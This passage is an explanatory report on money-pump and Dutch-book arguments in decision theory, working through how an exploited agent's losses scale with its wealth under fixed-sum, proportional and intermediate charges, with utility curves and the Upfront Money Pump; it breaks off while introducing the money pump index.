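# How money-pump and Dutch-book losses scale with an agent's wealth

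## What are money pumps and Dutch books, and in what sense can a loss depend on wealth?

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts because of its preferences and that leaves it with what it started with, minus some money. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers and economists use both to argue that a rational agent's preferences and degrees of belief must meet certain consistency conditions. Most of these arguments require only that the agent lose some money, so they leave open how the loss changes as the agent gets richer and whether that change matters.

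### The dean and the professor

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a story set in 1955. A dean has offered a professor contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean also has two other contracts, an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers C to A because it pays much more. He prefers B to C, and A to B, because in each case the title is better and the pay only a little lower. The dean charges $20 for each swap. The professor pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

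The example comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (1955), in which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes were looking for formal criteria of rational choice. They credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson doubts that they had exploitation in mind. They may have meant only that the professor would regret picking any of the three contracts, since he always likes another better. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" in 1965.

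Preferences like these (A over B, B over C, C over A) are cyclic. They can arise without carelessness. The professor chooses by rank when the gap in pay is small and by pay when the gap is large. In Gustafsson's coffee example, someone cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, so they prefer one lump to two and two to three to keep their sugar intake down. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three.

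The charge per cycle is the total the agent pays in one full round, here $60. The exploiter does not have to spread it over the three swaps. In the standard version of the argument, the first two swaps are free and the exploiter charges only for the last, in which the agent trades B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. Gustafsson calls A− a *souring* of A, meaning that it is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. If A− is A with a little less money, the pump works as long as the agent prefers A to A− and A− to B.

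Gustafsson argues that such an A− exists because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up something, perhaps very little, to have it. He gives the same reply to the agent who hopes to escape by never giving anything up. The principle guarantees a loss above zero but doesn't specify how large it is. The loss also doesn't have to be money. Gustafsson points out that an agent that does not care about money does nothing irrational by giving it away.

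The professor loses money because he judges each swap as if it were the only one, which Gustafsson calls *myopic choice*. Suppose instead that he knows the whole sequence in advance and reasons backwards from the end. At the last swap he would pay to leave B, so taking B at the second swap would leave him with A−. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse the second swap and keep C. The first swap is therefore a choice between A and C, and he takes C. He ends up as an assistant professor after one trade, having paid nothing (in the version where only the last swap costs money). Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard argument, but he builds other sequences of offers that exploit agents with foresight too.

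### Dutch books

Degrees of belief can go wrong in a similar way. The usual assumption, which Hájek sets out and then criticises in *Dutch Book Arguments*, is that an agent's degree of belief determines how much it values a bet. If an agent believes a claim to degree 0.5, it values at 50 cents a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and will buy or sell the bet at that price. The stake is the amount the bet pays if it wins.

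The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent that believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. Suppose the statement is that it will rain tomorrow. The agent pays 51 cents for a $1 bet on rain and 51 cents for a $1 bet on no rain. Exactly one bet wins, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1 and loses two cents whether or not it rains. If both degrees of belief were 0.49, an exploiter would instead buy both bets from the agent for 98 cents and collect $1.

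With the same stake *S* on both bets, and prices per dollar of stake *q* for rain and *r* for no rain, the exploiter's gain is

*S* × (*q* + *r* − 1).

Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, derives the same formula for any number of events of which exactly one must happen. If the bracket is positive the exploiter sells the bets, if it is negative the exploiter buys them, and if it is zero there is nothing to gain. The agent's beliefs fix the bracket and someone else may fix *S*. Two cents on a stake of $1 becomes $60, the dean's takings, on a stake of $3,000. (Philosophers who want to compare incoherent agents divide the sure loss by some measure of the money at risk, and call the result a rate of incoherence.)

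Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy had the idea independently. According to Gillies, Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926 but it came out only in 1931, after his death, while de Finetti had a full account by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. Ramsey mentioned the losing book only in passing. Later writers turned it into the theorem that whenever an agent's prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses for certain. Lehman and Kemeny, both in 1955, proved the converse, that prices which obey the axioms allow no such set. Without the converse, the theorem would give no reason to obey the axioms, since agents who obeyed them might also face sure losses.

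Anyone who looks at the two rain bets together sees an offer of $1 for $1.02 and turns it down. The agent buys because it judges each bet alone, without adding it to the others it holds. Economists call this narrow bracketing, and it is the Dutch book's counterpart to the professor's short-sightedness. Hájek objects that the argument assumes a collection of bets is worth the sum of what the bets are worth one by one, which an agent may reasonably deny. A money pump charges the agent every round, so the total loss grows with the number of rounds, whereas a single pair of bets can cause a loss of any size if the stake is high enough.

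### Three measures of a loss

The professor lost $60. Whether that is a lot depends on the measure, and there are at least three: dollars, share of the agent's wealth, and loss of utility, meaning how much worse off the agent is by its own standards. If a person with $6,000 and a person with $6 billion each go once round the dean's cycle, they lose the same number of dollars, but the loss is one per cent of the first person's wealth and one part in a hundred million of the second's.

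Measuring the loss in utility takes more care. Two people's utilities have no common unit, so it is cleaner to compare the same agent, with the same tastes, at $6,000 and at $6 billion. The size of the utility loss at each level then depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the agent gets richer. Three standard utility curves give very different results.

| Measure of the $60 loss | With $6,000 | With $6 billion | Loss when poor ÷ loss when rich |
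|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Share of wealth | 1% | 0.000001% | 1,000,000 |
| Utility, if utility is wealth itself | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Utility, if utility is the square root of wealth | 0.39 | 0.00039 | about 1,000 |
| Utility, if utility is the natural logarithm of wealth | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | about 1,000,000 |

The utility figures can be compared only within a row, since each curve has its own unit. On the logarithmic curve, the loss in utility closely tracks the share of wealth lost. On the straight line, it is proportional to the dollars lost, so a billionaire with this utility function minds the same dollar loss exactly as much as he did when he was poor.

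No utility function can represent the professor's cyclic preferences over the three contracts, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. We can still measure his loss along the dimension of money by comparing contract A with contract A less $60. His preferences over that pair may be consistent, and the utility rows of the table require only those preferences.

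Real utility is also less smooth than any of these curves. Hájek's example is someone who needs $1 for the bus home and will gamble at bad odds to get it. Similarly, the $60 loss reduces the utility of a person who has $6,000 and owes $5,950 in rent tomorrow by much more than a smooth curve would suggest. Such cases are probably more common among people with little money, which makes the utility gap between poor and rich wider than the smooth curves show, though it is hard to say in general by how much.

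The founders of the Dutch book argument disagreed about how to measure stakes. De Finetti, at least in his early papers, used money, while Ramsey used utility. Gillies sides with the early de Finetti, provided the stake is small relative to the bettor's wealth. He says a £500 bet on tomorrow's rain would be unreasonable for someone whose entire savings are £500 but might be quite reasonable for a billionaire. Ramsey had worried that people would not bother to think about stakes small enough to be safe. Gillies replies that one can usually find a stake that does no harm but still gets the bettor's attention.

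The loss from incoherent beliefs depends on the stake, which can rise with the bettor's wealth. Suppose a rich agent and a poor agent each assign probability 0.51 to rain and 0.51 to no rain. If both bet at a stake of £500, each loses £10. If each instead stakes one per cent of its wealth, each loses 0.02 per cent of its wealth, which is a small sum for the poor agent but may be a large one for the rich agent. Ramsey's way of setting stakes has a similar effect if an extra pound adds less utility as wealth grows, because a stake worth the same in utility is then worth more pounds to the richer agent. The agents' beliefs do not determine which way the stakes are set.

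### Two models and two arguments

In *fixed-sum extraction*, the agent loses the same amount of money per cycle at every level of wealth, while in *proportional extraction* the agent loses the same share of their wealth. For a person with $6,000, the dean's $60 fits both models, since it could be a flat fee or a 1% charge. For a person with $6 billion, the flat fee would still be $60, but the 1% charge would be $60 million.

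The wealth elasticity of the charge is the percentage by which the charge per cycle rises when wealth rises by one per cent. It is 0 for fixed-sum extraction and 1 for proportional extraction, but it can take other values. The definition of cyclic preferences does not determine its value. Gustafsson's principle about margins implies that the charge is above zero at each level of wealth, which is compatible with either model.

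Whether wealth protects an agent from exploitation depends on how the exploiter charges and how the harm is measured. If the agent has logarithmic utility, a one per cent charge lowers its utility by the same amount whether it has $6,000 or $6 billion, while a flat $60 charge has almost no effect at $6 billion. If the agent's utility is simply its wealth, the flat charge lowers utility by the same amount at every level of wealth, and the one per cent charge lowers it more as wealth grows.

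It also matters what the loss is supposed to prove. One use of it is to argue that inconsistency is irrational. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality as showing that an otherwise rational agent who violates it would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing beforehand what choices it faced. The situation only has to be possible, so nobody needs to actually exploit the agent. The agent must know its choices beforehand because losing to someone better informed doesn't show a fault in its preferences. Hájek describes a related reading of the Dutch book, going back to Ramsey, on which the sure loss only dramatises an existing flaw, which is that the agent values the same thing differently depending on how it is described. If that is right, the flaw is the same whether the loss is two cents or $60 million.

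The other argument is a prediction that exploitation will push agents towards consistency. Agents who lose money because of their preferences will notice and correct them, or go broke and drop out, so the agents who remain (especially the successful ones) will be more or less consistent. This is an empirical claim, and its truth depends on which agents and exploiters exist and how they behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several ways in which an incoherent agent may never lose anything. It may not meet a clever bookmaker, it may refuse to bet, or it may find itself on the winning side, because reversing the bets that guarantee it a loss gives it a guaranteed gain. Hájek adds that the mere possibility of an exploiter is a poor guide to action, much as the possibility of dying painfully in Venice is a poor reason to stay away from the city.

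These points count against the claim about irrationality mainly if one takes the bookmaker story literally. They count directly against the forecast, for which the size of the loss also matters. An agent that expects to go round the cycle once and lose $60 will sensibly leave the cycle alone if finding and removing it would cost $1,000, but spending the $1,000 is worthwhile if one round would lose $60 million.

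## How does a fortune shrink when each cycle costs a fixed sum, a fixed share, or something between?

After one round of the cycle the professor is $60 poorer, and the dean, Gustafsson adds, "is only getting started". If the rounds continue, how long the professor's money lasts depends on how the charge changes as his wealth falls. The formulas and figures below are original to this report. They assume an agent that never learns, has no other income and is always offered another round. Real agents would probably make their money last longer.

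### Three depletion formulas

If each cycle costs a fixed sum *c*, an agent with initial wealth *W* has *W* − *nc* left after *n* cycles and is broke after *W*/*c* cycles. The number of cycles it lasts is therefore proportional to its initial wealth. At $60 a cycle, $6,000 lasts 100 cycles, $6 million lasts 100,000 and $6 billion lasts 100 million.

Under proportional extraction the agent pays a share *f* of whatever it has at the time. One cycle leaves *W*(1 − *f*), a second leaves *W*(1 − *f*)², and *n* cycles leave

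*W*(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If each cycle takes a share *f* of the fortune, the fortune halves after *n* cycles, where (1 − *f*)ⁿ = ½. Starting wealth *W* does not appear in that equation, so the half-life is the same for everyone. At 1% a cycle, both $6,000 and $6 billion halve in 69 cycles. The formula never reaches zero, but the fortune eventually falls below one cent. That takes about 1,320 cycles starting from $6,000 and about 2,700, roughly twice as many, starting from $6 billion.

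For charges between these two, suppose the agent pays *kW*ʰ per cycle, where *k* is a constant and *h* is the wealth elasticity of the charge. Setting *h* = 0 gives a fixed sum and *h* = 1 a fixed share. When *h* lies between 0 and 1, the richer agent pays more dollars but a smaller share. If each charge is small relative to wealth, one can treat the decline as continuous:

d*W*/d*n* = −*kW*ʰ.

Dividing both sides by *W*ʰ and integrating shows that *W*¹⁻ʰ falls by the same amount, *k*(1 − *h*), in every cycle. It therefore reaches zero after

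*W*¹⁻ʰ / (*k*(1 − *h*))

cycles. The same number comes from taking wealth divided by the first charge and dividing the result by 1 − *h*. With *h* = ½, for example, the agent lasts twice as long as it would if the first charge never changed.

To compare the rules, we assume the agent with $6,000 pays $60 in its first cycle under each of them. With *h* = ½, the agent with $6 million then pays about $1,900 in its first cycle, and the agent with $6 billion pays $60,000.

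| Starting wealth | Fixed $60: cycles to lose half / all | *h* = ½: cycles to lose half / all | 1% share: cycles to lose half / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 50 / 100 | 59 / 200 | 69 / never |
| $6 million | 50,000 / 100,000 | 1,850 / 6,300 | 69 / never |
| $6 billion | 50 million / 100 million | 58,600 / 200,000 | 69 / never |

The continuous approximation is good enough here. In the $6,000 case at *h* = ½, calculating the losses one cycle at a time shows that the money runs out in the 197th cycle, compared with the 200th under the approximation.

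A higher elasticity hurts the two richer agents but helps the poorest one. The poorest agent loses $60 in the first cycle under all three rules. After that, the flat fee stays at $60, while the charges that depend on wealth fall as the agent gets poorer.

The elasticity can vary with wealth. Suppose the exploiter charges a flat $30 plus 0.5% of wealth each cycle. The agent with $6,000 again pays $60 at first, half of it from each part, and the elasticity there is ½. At $6 million the flat fee is negligible and the elasticity is almost 1. The percentage accounts for most of each loss until wealth falls below $6,000, when the flat fee becomes the larger part. With these charges, the three fortunes last about 140, 1,380 and 2,760 cycles.

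An elasticity above 1 is also possible, but only over a limited range of wealth. If the charge is 1% of wealth at $6,000 and rises with the square of wealth, it equals the whole fortune at $600,000, so it cannot keep rising at that rate.

### Cycles per year

A fixed charge protects a rich agent only if something also limits how often the agent pays it. At one cycle a day, a $60 charge exhausts $6,000 in 100 days, $6 million in about 274 years and $6 billion in about 274,000 years. At a thousand cycles a second, which is feasible only if software makes the trades on both sides, the same charge exhausts $6 billion in about 28 hours.

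The number of trades may not provide that limit either. In Gustafsson's Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, an agent that reasons backwards from the end of a long enough series of possible offers pays over $1,000,000 in the first trade for something it could have kept for free. This requires the agent's preferences to stay the same when every option improves by the same small sum, such as a penny. Such an agent can lose in one trade what the professor would lose in more than 16,000 rounds with the dean.

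The loss per year is the charge per cycle multiplied by the number of cycles in the year. If the charge varies with wealth as *W*ʰ and the number of cycles as *W*ᵍ, the yearly loss varies as *W*ʰ⁺ᵍ, so the two elasticities add. Suppose an agent pays a fixed $60 per cycle and completes one cycle a year for every $6,000 it owns. With $6,000 it loses $60 a year. With $6 billion it completes a million cycles and loses $60 million. Both losses are 1% of wealth, so the yearly loss is proportional to wealth even though the charge per cycle is fixed.

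A larger agent could easily lose more by going through more cycles. A university with a thousand professors who each make a separate payment of the same size to the dean loses a thousand times as much as a university with one. An investor who holds a thousand identical contracts might swap them one at a time for $60 each or in a single block for $60,000. We could count this as a thousand cycles or one, but the yearly loss is the same either way, so it is the safer figure for comparing agents of different sizes.

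A percentage charge per cycle can also produce a fixed yearly loss. If an agent loses 1% of its wealth per cycle but completes cycles half as often whenever its wealth doubles, it loses the same number of dollars a year at every level of wealth. The charge per cycle alone therefore doesn't show whether wealth protects the agent.

### When investment returns cover the loss

Most fortunes earn something. Let the agent earn a return *r* each year and pay a total of *C* in fixed charges at the end of it. Next year's wealth is then *W*(1 + *r*) − *C*, which equals this year's wealth when

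*W* = *C*/*r*.

An agent's break-even wealth is the amount whose annual return equals the pump's annual cost. A thousand cycles a year at $60 each cost $60,000, so at an annual return of 5% the break-even wealth is $1.2 million. An agent with more than that grows richer despite the pump.

University endowment managers are familiar with the same calculation. Dybvig (1998), in *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending*, points out that a $100 million portfolio earning 5% interest can fund at most $5 million a year forever. This limit is the same whether the money pays for scholarships or goes to an exploiter.

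The break-even point of $1.2 million is unstable, because the gap between it and the agent's wealth widens by 5% each year, whether the agent starts above or below it. An agent that starts with $1.1 million runs out of money in about 51 years, while one that starts with $1.3 million doubles its money in about 54. The effect shows much sooner when the agent starts further from the break-even point. The agent with $6,000 is broke in just over five weeks. The agent with $6 million has about $9 million after ten years, against $9.8 million if nobody had exploited it.

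Proportional extraction has no such threshold. If the agent loses a share *s* of its wealth over the year, it ends with *W*(1 + *r*)(1 − *s*), and it breaks even when

*s* = *r*/(1 + *r*).

An agent earning a 5% return breaks even if it loses about 4.8% of its wealth a year, however rich it is. If each cycle takes 1%, its wealth therefore grows at four cycles a year but shrinks at five. At a thousand cycles a year, $6 billion shrinks to about $270,000 in the first year, including returns. The fixed charge would have cost the same agent $60,000.

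When the charge is between a fixed sum and a fixed share, a break-even wealth exists but may be very high. With the same 5% return, thousand cycles a year and $60 first charge at a wealth of $6,000, the break-even wealth in the continuous approximation is $6,000 × 200^(1/(1−*h*)). For a fixed sum, this gives the $1.2 million above. For *h* = ½ it gives $240 million, so the agent with $6 million, which was safe from the fixed charge, goes broke in about seven years, while the agent with $6 billion still grows. For *h* = 0.9 the break-even wealth is about 6 × 10²⁶ dollars, far more than all the money in the world. When the agent trades this often, an elasticity a little below 1 is, for practical purposes, the same as proportional extraction.

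These figures change because returns vary from year to year, the agent spends money on itself, and rich agents may earn more than poor ones.

An investment that gains 25% one year and loses 15% the next has an average return of 5%, but it turns $100 into $125 and then $106.25, which is growth of only about 3.1% a year. This variability lowers the break-even share from 4.8% to about 3.0%. *Portfolio Choice with Sustainable Spending* (Campbell and Sigalov, 2020) treats the choice between these two averages as a central question for endowments. If a fund pays out its arithmetic mean return (the 5%), its wealth approaches zero with ever-increasing probability. The paper emphasizes the version of its model in which the fund pays out only the geometric mean (the 3.1%).

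Dybvig gives a more realistic case. A portfolio has a mean return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, inflation is 3%, and the owner withdraws 4.5% a year. The fund's real value tends to zero almost surely, even though the usual calculation gives a real return of 7%, well above the withdrawal rate. Volatility reduces typical growth by roughly half the variance, or 4.5 points, and inflation takes another 3. That leaves typical real growth of about 2.5%, which is less than the 4.5% withdrawn. An exploiter who took 4.5% a year from such a portfolio would therefore eventually drain it.

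Variable returns also raise the wealth an agent needs in order to be certain of covering a fixed charge. Dybvig argues that nobody can sustain for certain a perpetual payment larger than the fund times the riskless rate. Stocks may well pay more, but with a significant chance of a shortfall. He suggests 3% as a plausible safe return after inflation, at which the break-even wealth for $60,000 a year is $2 million instead of $1.2 million. Safe rates can also fall much lower. Campbell and Sigalov chart the yield on 20-year inflation-protected US government bonds, which went from almost 4% in the late 1990s to below zero in 2020. At a safe real return of zero, no finite fortune covers a fixed charge for ever, though $6 billion would still last 100,000 years at $60,000 a year. (All this assumes that the exploiter raises the $60 in line with prices. If it doesn't, inflation wears the charge down.)

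The agent's own spending also uses up part of the return that could otherwise cover losses to the pump. US endowments with at least $100 million distribute about 4.5% of their market value a year on average, according to research that Campbell and Sigalov cite. If an agent earns a steady 5% a year and spends 4.5% of its wealth at the start of each year, the break-even share falls to about 0.5% a year, and the break-even wealth for $60,000 in fixed annual charges rises from $1.2 million to $12 million.

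The third complication favours the rich. The break-even share is the same at every level of wealth only if everyone earns the same return, and in Norway richer people earn more. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used 12 years of tax records covering the whole population. They found that the yearly return was 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of net worth than at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. If a poorer agent earns 2% and a richer one 12%, for instance, their break-even shares are 2.0% and 10.7%. The richer agent's wealth might therefore keep growing under a proportional charge that slowly ruins the poorer one.

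It is unclear how far that applies to a very rich agent with cyclic preferences. The 90th percentile of wealth in Norway is far below $6 billion. Fagereng and colleagues attribute the persistence of the differences partly to financial sophistication and information, and an agent that keeps paying to get its own contract back may have little of either.

### From money to utility

To convert these dollar losses into utility, we can use a family of curves common in economics called power utility, in which an extra dollar is worth *W*^(−γ) to an agent with wealth *W*. Here γ (gamma), the agent's relative risk aversion, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. The three utility curves compared earlier have γ = 0, ½ and 1.

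These curves normally describe the utility of spending, but they can also describe the utility of wealth. Campbell and Sigalov start from a standard model in which an investor lives forever, has power utility over spending, and faces the same distribution of returns at all times. In that model, the utility of the investor's wealth also follows a power curve with the same γ.

A small charge of *kW*ʰ lowers utility by roughly the number of dollars times the value of each dollar, which is

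*kW*ʰ × *W*^(−γ) = *kW*^(*h*−γ).

So the utility loss per cycle rises with wealth if *h* is greater than γ, falls if *h* is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. The table extends the earlier comparison of wealth levels of $6,000 and $6 billion to charges that rise with wealth. Under every rule, the first charge at $6,000 is $60.

| Relative risk aversion | Fixed $60: loss when poor ÷ loss when rich | *h* = ½: loss when poor ÷ loss when rich | 1% share: loss when poor ÷ loss when rich |
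|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (utility is wealth itself) | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| γ = ½ (square root) | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| γ = 2 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 million |

For a 1% charge under logarithmic utility, the ratio is exactly 1, because wealth cancels out and the loss is always −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. If γ is above 1, the agent loses less utility when rich, even from a proportional charge. At γ = 2, utility is −1/*W*, so losing 1% of $6 billion ($60 million) reduces the agent's utility by a millionth as much as losing 1% of $6,000 ($60) did.

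Whether wealth protects people against a proportional charge, measured in utility, depends on which estimate of γ is used. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish large estimates, they found a mean of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance contexts. If γ is 1, a proportional charge reduces utility by the same amount at every level of wealth. If γ is between 2 and 7, the loss of utility is much smaller for wealthier people.

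The higher estimates shouldn't be taken too literally, though. At γ = 7, the table's entry for a 1% share would be 10³⁶. The studies infer γ from how people's spending moves with returns over time, which provides little evidence about one agent at two levels of wealth a million times apart. γ may not be constant over that range, and a non-human agent may not have a γ of this size.

The comparison also changes as the cycles continue. Under logarithmic utility, the agent that pays 1% of its wealth loses the same 0.01 of utility in every cycle. The agent that pays a flat $60 loses far less at first if it has $6 billion, but its loss per cycle grows as its wealth shrinks, reaching 0.01 when about $6,000 is left. The payment that takes the agent from $120 to $60 lowers its utility by 0.69, and the last one, which leaves it with nothing, lowers its utility by an infinite amount because the logarithm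 has no lower limit. The loss from the last payment is also infinite for every γ above 1. An agent with such preferences should care very much whether a fixed charge will ever exhaust its wealth, and with $6 billion and a limited number of cycles it won't.

An agent can lose little utility in a cycle and still be willing to pay a lot to avoid it. Whatever its γ, an agent with $6 billion that faces a 1% charge should pay up to $60 million to escape one cycle, since it would have more money left. Risk aversion affects the decision only when the repair takes something other than money. Suppose that finding the inconsistency takes a week of tedious thought, which is equally unpleasant at any wealth. At γ = 1 the agent has the same reason to do the work whether it is rich or poor, but at γ = 2 it may do the work when it has $6,000 and not when it has $6 billion, unless it can hire someone to do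 it.

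## Does a richer agent pay more to go round the same cycle?

The dean charges the professor $20 a swap, but he could probably charge more. The most he can charge for each swap is the most the professor would pay to trade his current contract for the new one. The most he can charge for a full round is the sum of those three amounts. Whether a richer agent pays more therefore depends on how those amounts change with wealth.

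### The margin behind each swap

Gustafsson calls the principle that every preference has some margin *Unidimensional Continuity of Preference*. If an agent prefers X to Y, there is a souring of X, written X−, such that the agent prefers X to X− and X− to Y.

The principle even allows the charge to fall as the agent gets richer. Suppose an agent pays $60 a cycle when it has $6,000, and the charge halves whenever its wealth doubles (a wealth elasticity of −1). At $6 billion it still pays a positive amount, six thousandths of a cent.

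We need to know more about the preferences to find the size of a margin. Suppose that the contracts last one year and that the professor chooses by rank until the gap in pay reaches $750, and then by pay. The full professorship (A) pays $500 less than the associate professorship (B), so he will pay up to $250 to move from B to A before the gap reaches $750. The same holds for moving from C to B, where the gap is also $500. The assistant professorship (C) pays $1,000 more than A, so he will pay up to $250 to move from A to C before the gap shrinks to $750. The dean can take just under $750 a round.

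That total equals the threshold, and this is no accident. For any threshold *t* between $500 and $1,000, the three margins add up to

2(*t* − 500) + (1,000 − *t*) = *t*.

Below $500 the professor always chooses by pay, and above $1,000 he always chooses by rank. In both ranges his preferences form no cycle, so the dean earns nothing.

A richer professor might well care less about a given gap in pay. Suppose his threshold is 12.5% of his wealth, which is $750 when he has $6,000. He then has cyclic preferences only while his wealth is between $4,000 and $8,000, and within that range the charge rises in proportion to wealth. With $6 billion he always takes the full professorship, so nobody can pump him with these three contracts.

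### Fixed goods and portfolios

The contracts in this example stay the same however rich the professor is, but other options grow with their owner's wealth. Suppose an investor keeps all his money in one of three funds: A returns 5% a year, B returns 5.5% with a little more risk, and C returns 6% with more risk still. He picks the safer fund when the gap in return is under 0.75 percentage points and the higher-return fund when the gap is larger. His preferences have the same structure as the professor's, with percentage points in place of dollars, so a round can cost him up to about 0.75% of his portfolio. That is $45 if he has $6,000 and $45 million if he has $6 billion.

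The result changes if the investor sets the threshold in dollars. With $6,000, a threshold of $45 equals 0.75 percentage points. With $6 billion, even the smaller gap in return between funds is worth $30 million a year, so an investor with a $45 threshold always chooses the fund with the higher return, and the cycle disappears.

| Options on offer | Threshold | Most a round can cost with $6,000 | Most a round can cost with $6 billion |
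|---|---|---|---|
| The same three contracts | $750 | $750 | $750 |
| The same three contracts | 12.5% of wealth | $750 | Nothing, since he always goes by rank |
| Three funds holding all his money | 0.75 percentage points | $45 | $45 million |
| Three funds holding all his money | $45 | $45 | Nothing, since he always goes by return |

In these examples, a cycle persists through a large change in wealth only if the options and the threshold both stay fixed or both grow with wealth. The first case gives fixed-sum extraction and the second gives proportional extraction. If only one of them grows, the agent becomes consistent, at least about these options, once it is rich enough.

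Real investors probably think partly in percentages and partly in dollars. An investor who compares funds by published returns and fees sees the same percentages whatever the size of the account. Such an investor could keep the same cyclic preferences even if their wealth grew a millionfold.

### How willingness to pay rises with wealth

Thresholds are only one source of cycles. A more general approach is to suppose that moving from one option to the next is worth a fixed amount of utility, *m*, however rich the agent is. On the power curves from the previous section, an extra dollar is worth *W*^(−γ) to an agent with wealth *W*. If the payment is small relative to wealth, the agent will therefore pay about

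*m* × *W*^γ

dollars for the move. The wealth elasticity of the charge is then γ, the agent's relative risk aversion, as long as the exploiter charges the full margin.

The agent then loses the same utility, *m*, at every level of wealth, so being rich gives it no protection by that measure.

In this model, γ determines how fast willingness to pay rises with wealth. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova found a mean of 1 for economics, which implies that willingness to pay rises in proportion to wealth, and a range of 2 to 7 for finance, which implies that it rises faster. These estimates concern ordinary spending. They don't show what anyone would pay to go round a cycle, or whether the utility of a swap stays fixed as its owner becomes a million times richer.

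The model can be badly wrong, as Gustafsson's coffee drinker shows. Suppose that with $6,000 they would pay one cent to have one lump of sugar instead of two. With γ = 1, the model predicts that they would pay $10,000 if they had $6 billion. They wouldn't, because a fresh cup with one lump costs a few dollars. If anyone can buy the good elsewhere, the cost of replacing it caps the charge, so the charge levels off as the agent gets richer. This cap doesn't apply to a good with no replacement for sale, such as a particular chair at a particular university.

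### The Upfront Money Pump

So far the agent has judged each swap on its own. An agent that reasons backwards avoids the standard pump, as the professor did when he stopped at the assistant professorship. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a sequence that exploits such an agent, called the Upfront Money Pump.

In the dean's office, the professor holds A and knows in advance that the dean will make up to three offers. The offers stop once the professor accepts one.

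1. He can pay a small sum and keep A, which leaves him with A−.
2. If he refuses, he can swap A for B, free of charge.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap A for C, free of charge.

At the third offer he would choose between C and A, and take C. At the second, refusing would lead to C, so he would choose between B and C, and take B. At the first, refusing would lead to B, so he chooses between A− and B, and takes A−. He has paid for a contract he already held and could have kept by refusing all three offers. The method also works for longer cycles, with one more free swap for each extra option.

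In 2000, Rabinowicz designed a pump for agents with foresight, in which the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses. His argument assumes that the agent trusts its future choices even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally, but an agent that has just made a mistake has some reason to doubt its next decision. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because, at each offer, an agent reasoning backward should accept, and accepting ends the dealing. The argument therefore only has to assume that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to do so, as long as it has made no mistake.

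The upfront payment has a lower cap than a full round of the standard pump, because it depends only on how much the professor prefers A to B. With a threshold of $750, he will pay up to $250 at the first offer, whereas a short-sighted professor would pay up to $750 over three swaps in the standard pump. But a short-sighted professor loses nothing in the Upfront Money Pump. He refuses the first offer because he prefers A to A−, refuses the second because he prefers A to B, and takes C for free at the third. An exploiter must therefore know how the agent reasons as well as what it prefers.

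### A million dollars in one trade

The Ruinous Upfront Money Pump uses a longer list of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz end the list with A for 3 cents, B for 2 cents and C for 1 cent. The earlier offers repeat A, B and C in the same order, and each costs one cent more than the next, so the first offer is A for $1,000,000.02.

The agent again reasons backward from the last offer. It would accept that offer, since it prefers C for 1 cent to A for nothing. It would accept the offer before that, since it prefers B for 2 cents to C for 1 cent. It prefers each earlier offer to the next in the same way, so it accepts the first of the 100,000,002 offers and pays over $1,000,000 to keep A. The exploiter never has to make the other offers.

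The argument requires the agent to be willing to pay one cent more for the option it prefers in each neighbouring pair of the cycle, however much both already cost. An agent with finite wealth can't do this at every price, but the exploiter only needs it to be willing at wealth levels down to what it would have left after paying.

Wealth effects can break the cycle before that point. The professor whose threshold is 12.5% of his wealth has cyclic preferences only while he has more than $4,000. If he starts with $6,000, the exploiter can take about $2,000. He chooses by pay alone when an offer would leave him with less than $4,000, so a longer list of offers earns the exploiter nothing more.

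An agent whose preference cycle persists at every level of wealth can lose nearly everything in the first trade, whether extraction is fixed-sum or proportional, because the exploiter can make the list of offers as long as needed. The two kinds of extraction require lists of different lengths. If the professor's margins stay at $250 each, the exploiter can space the offers almost $250 apart, and about 24 million offers cover $6 billion. If the investor's margins stay at 0.25% of his portfolio, about 8,100 offers take $6 billion down to $10. These are the same arithmetic and geometric declines as in the previous section, except that the agent goes through them in its head and pays the total at once.

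A professor with only $10 left probably wouldn't still give up pay for a better title. If an agent has little money, its preferences will probably change long before the exploiter has taken everything. For an agent with $6 billion, $1 million is less than 0.02% of its wealth, so it is much more plausible that its preferences would stay the same after losing that much. The agent must also believe that the exploiter would go through the whole list of 24 million offers, which would take about nine months at one offer a second.

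### The money pump index

None of these examples shows what margins real people have, but economists have tried to measure them from purchases. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) calculates how much money a trader could extract from a household, given what it bought and at what prices. If a household buys one basket of goods when another costs the same, its choice reveals that it likes the first at least as much. If the other is cheaper, the choice reveals a strict preference, meaning that the household likes the first more. The household is inconsistent if these preferences form a cycle with at least one strict preference.

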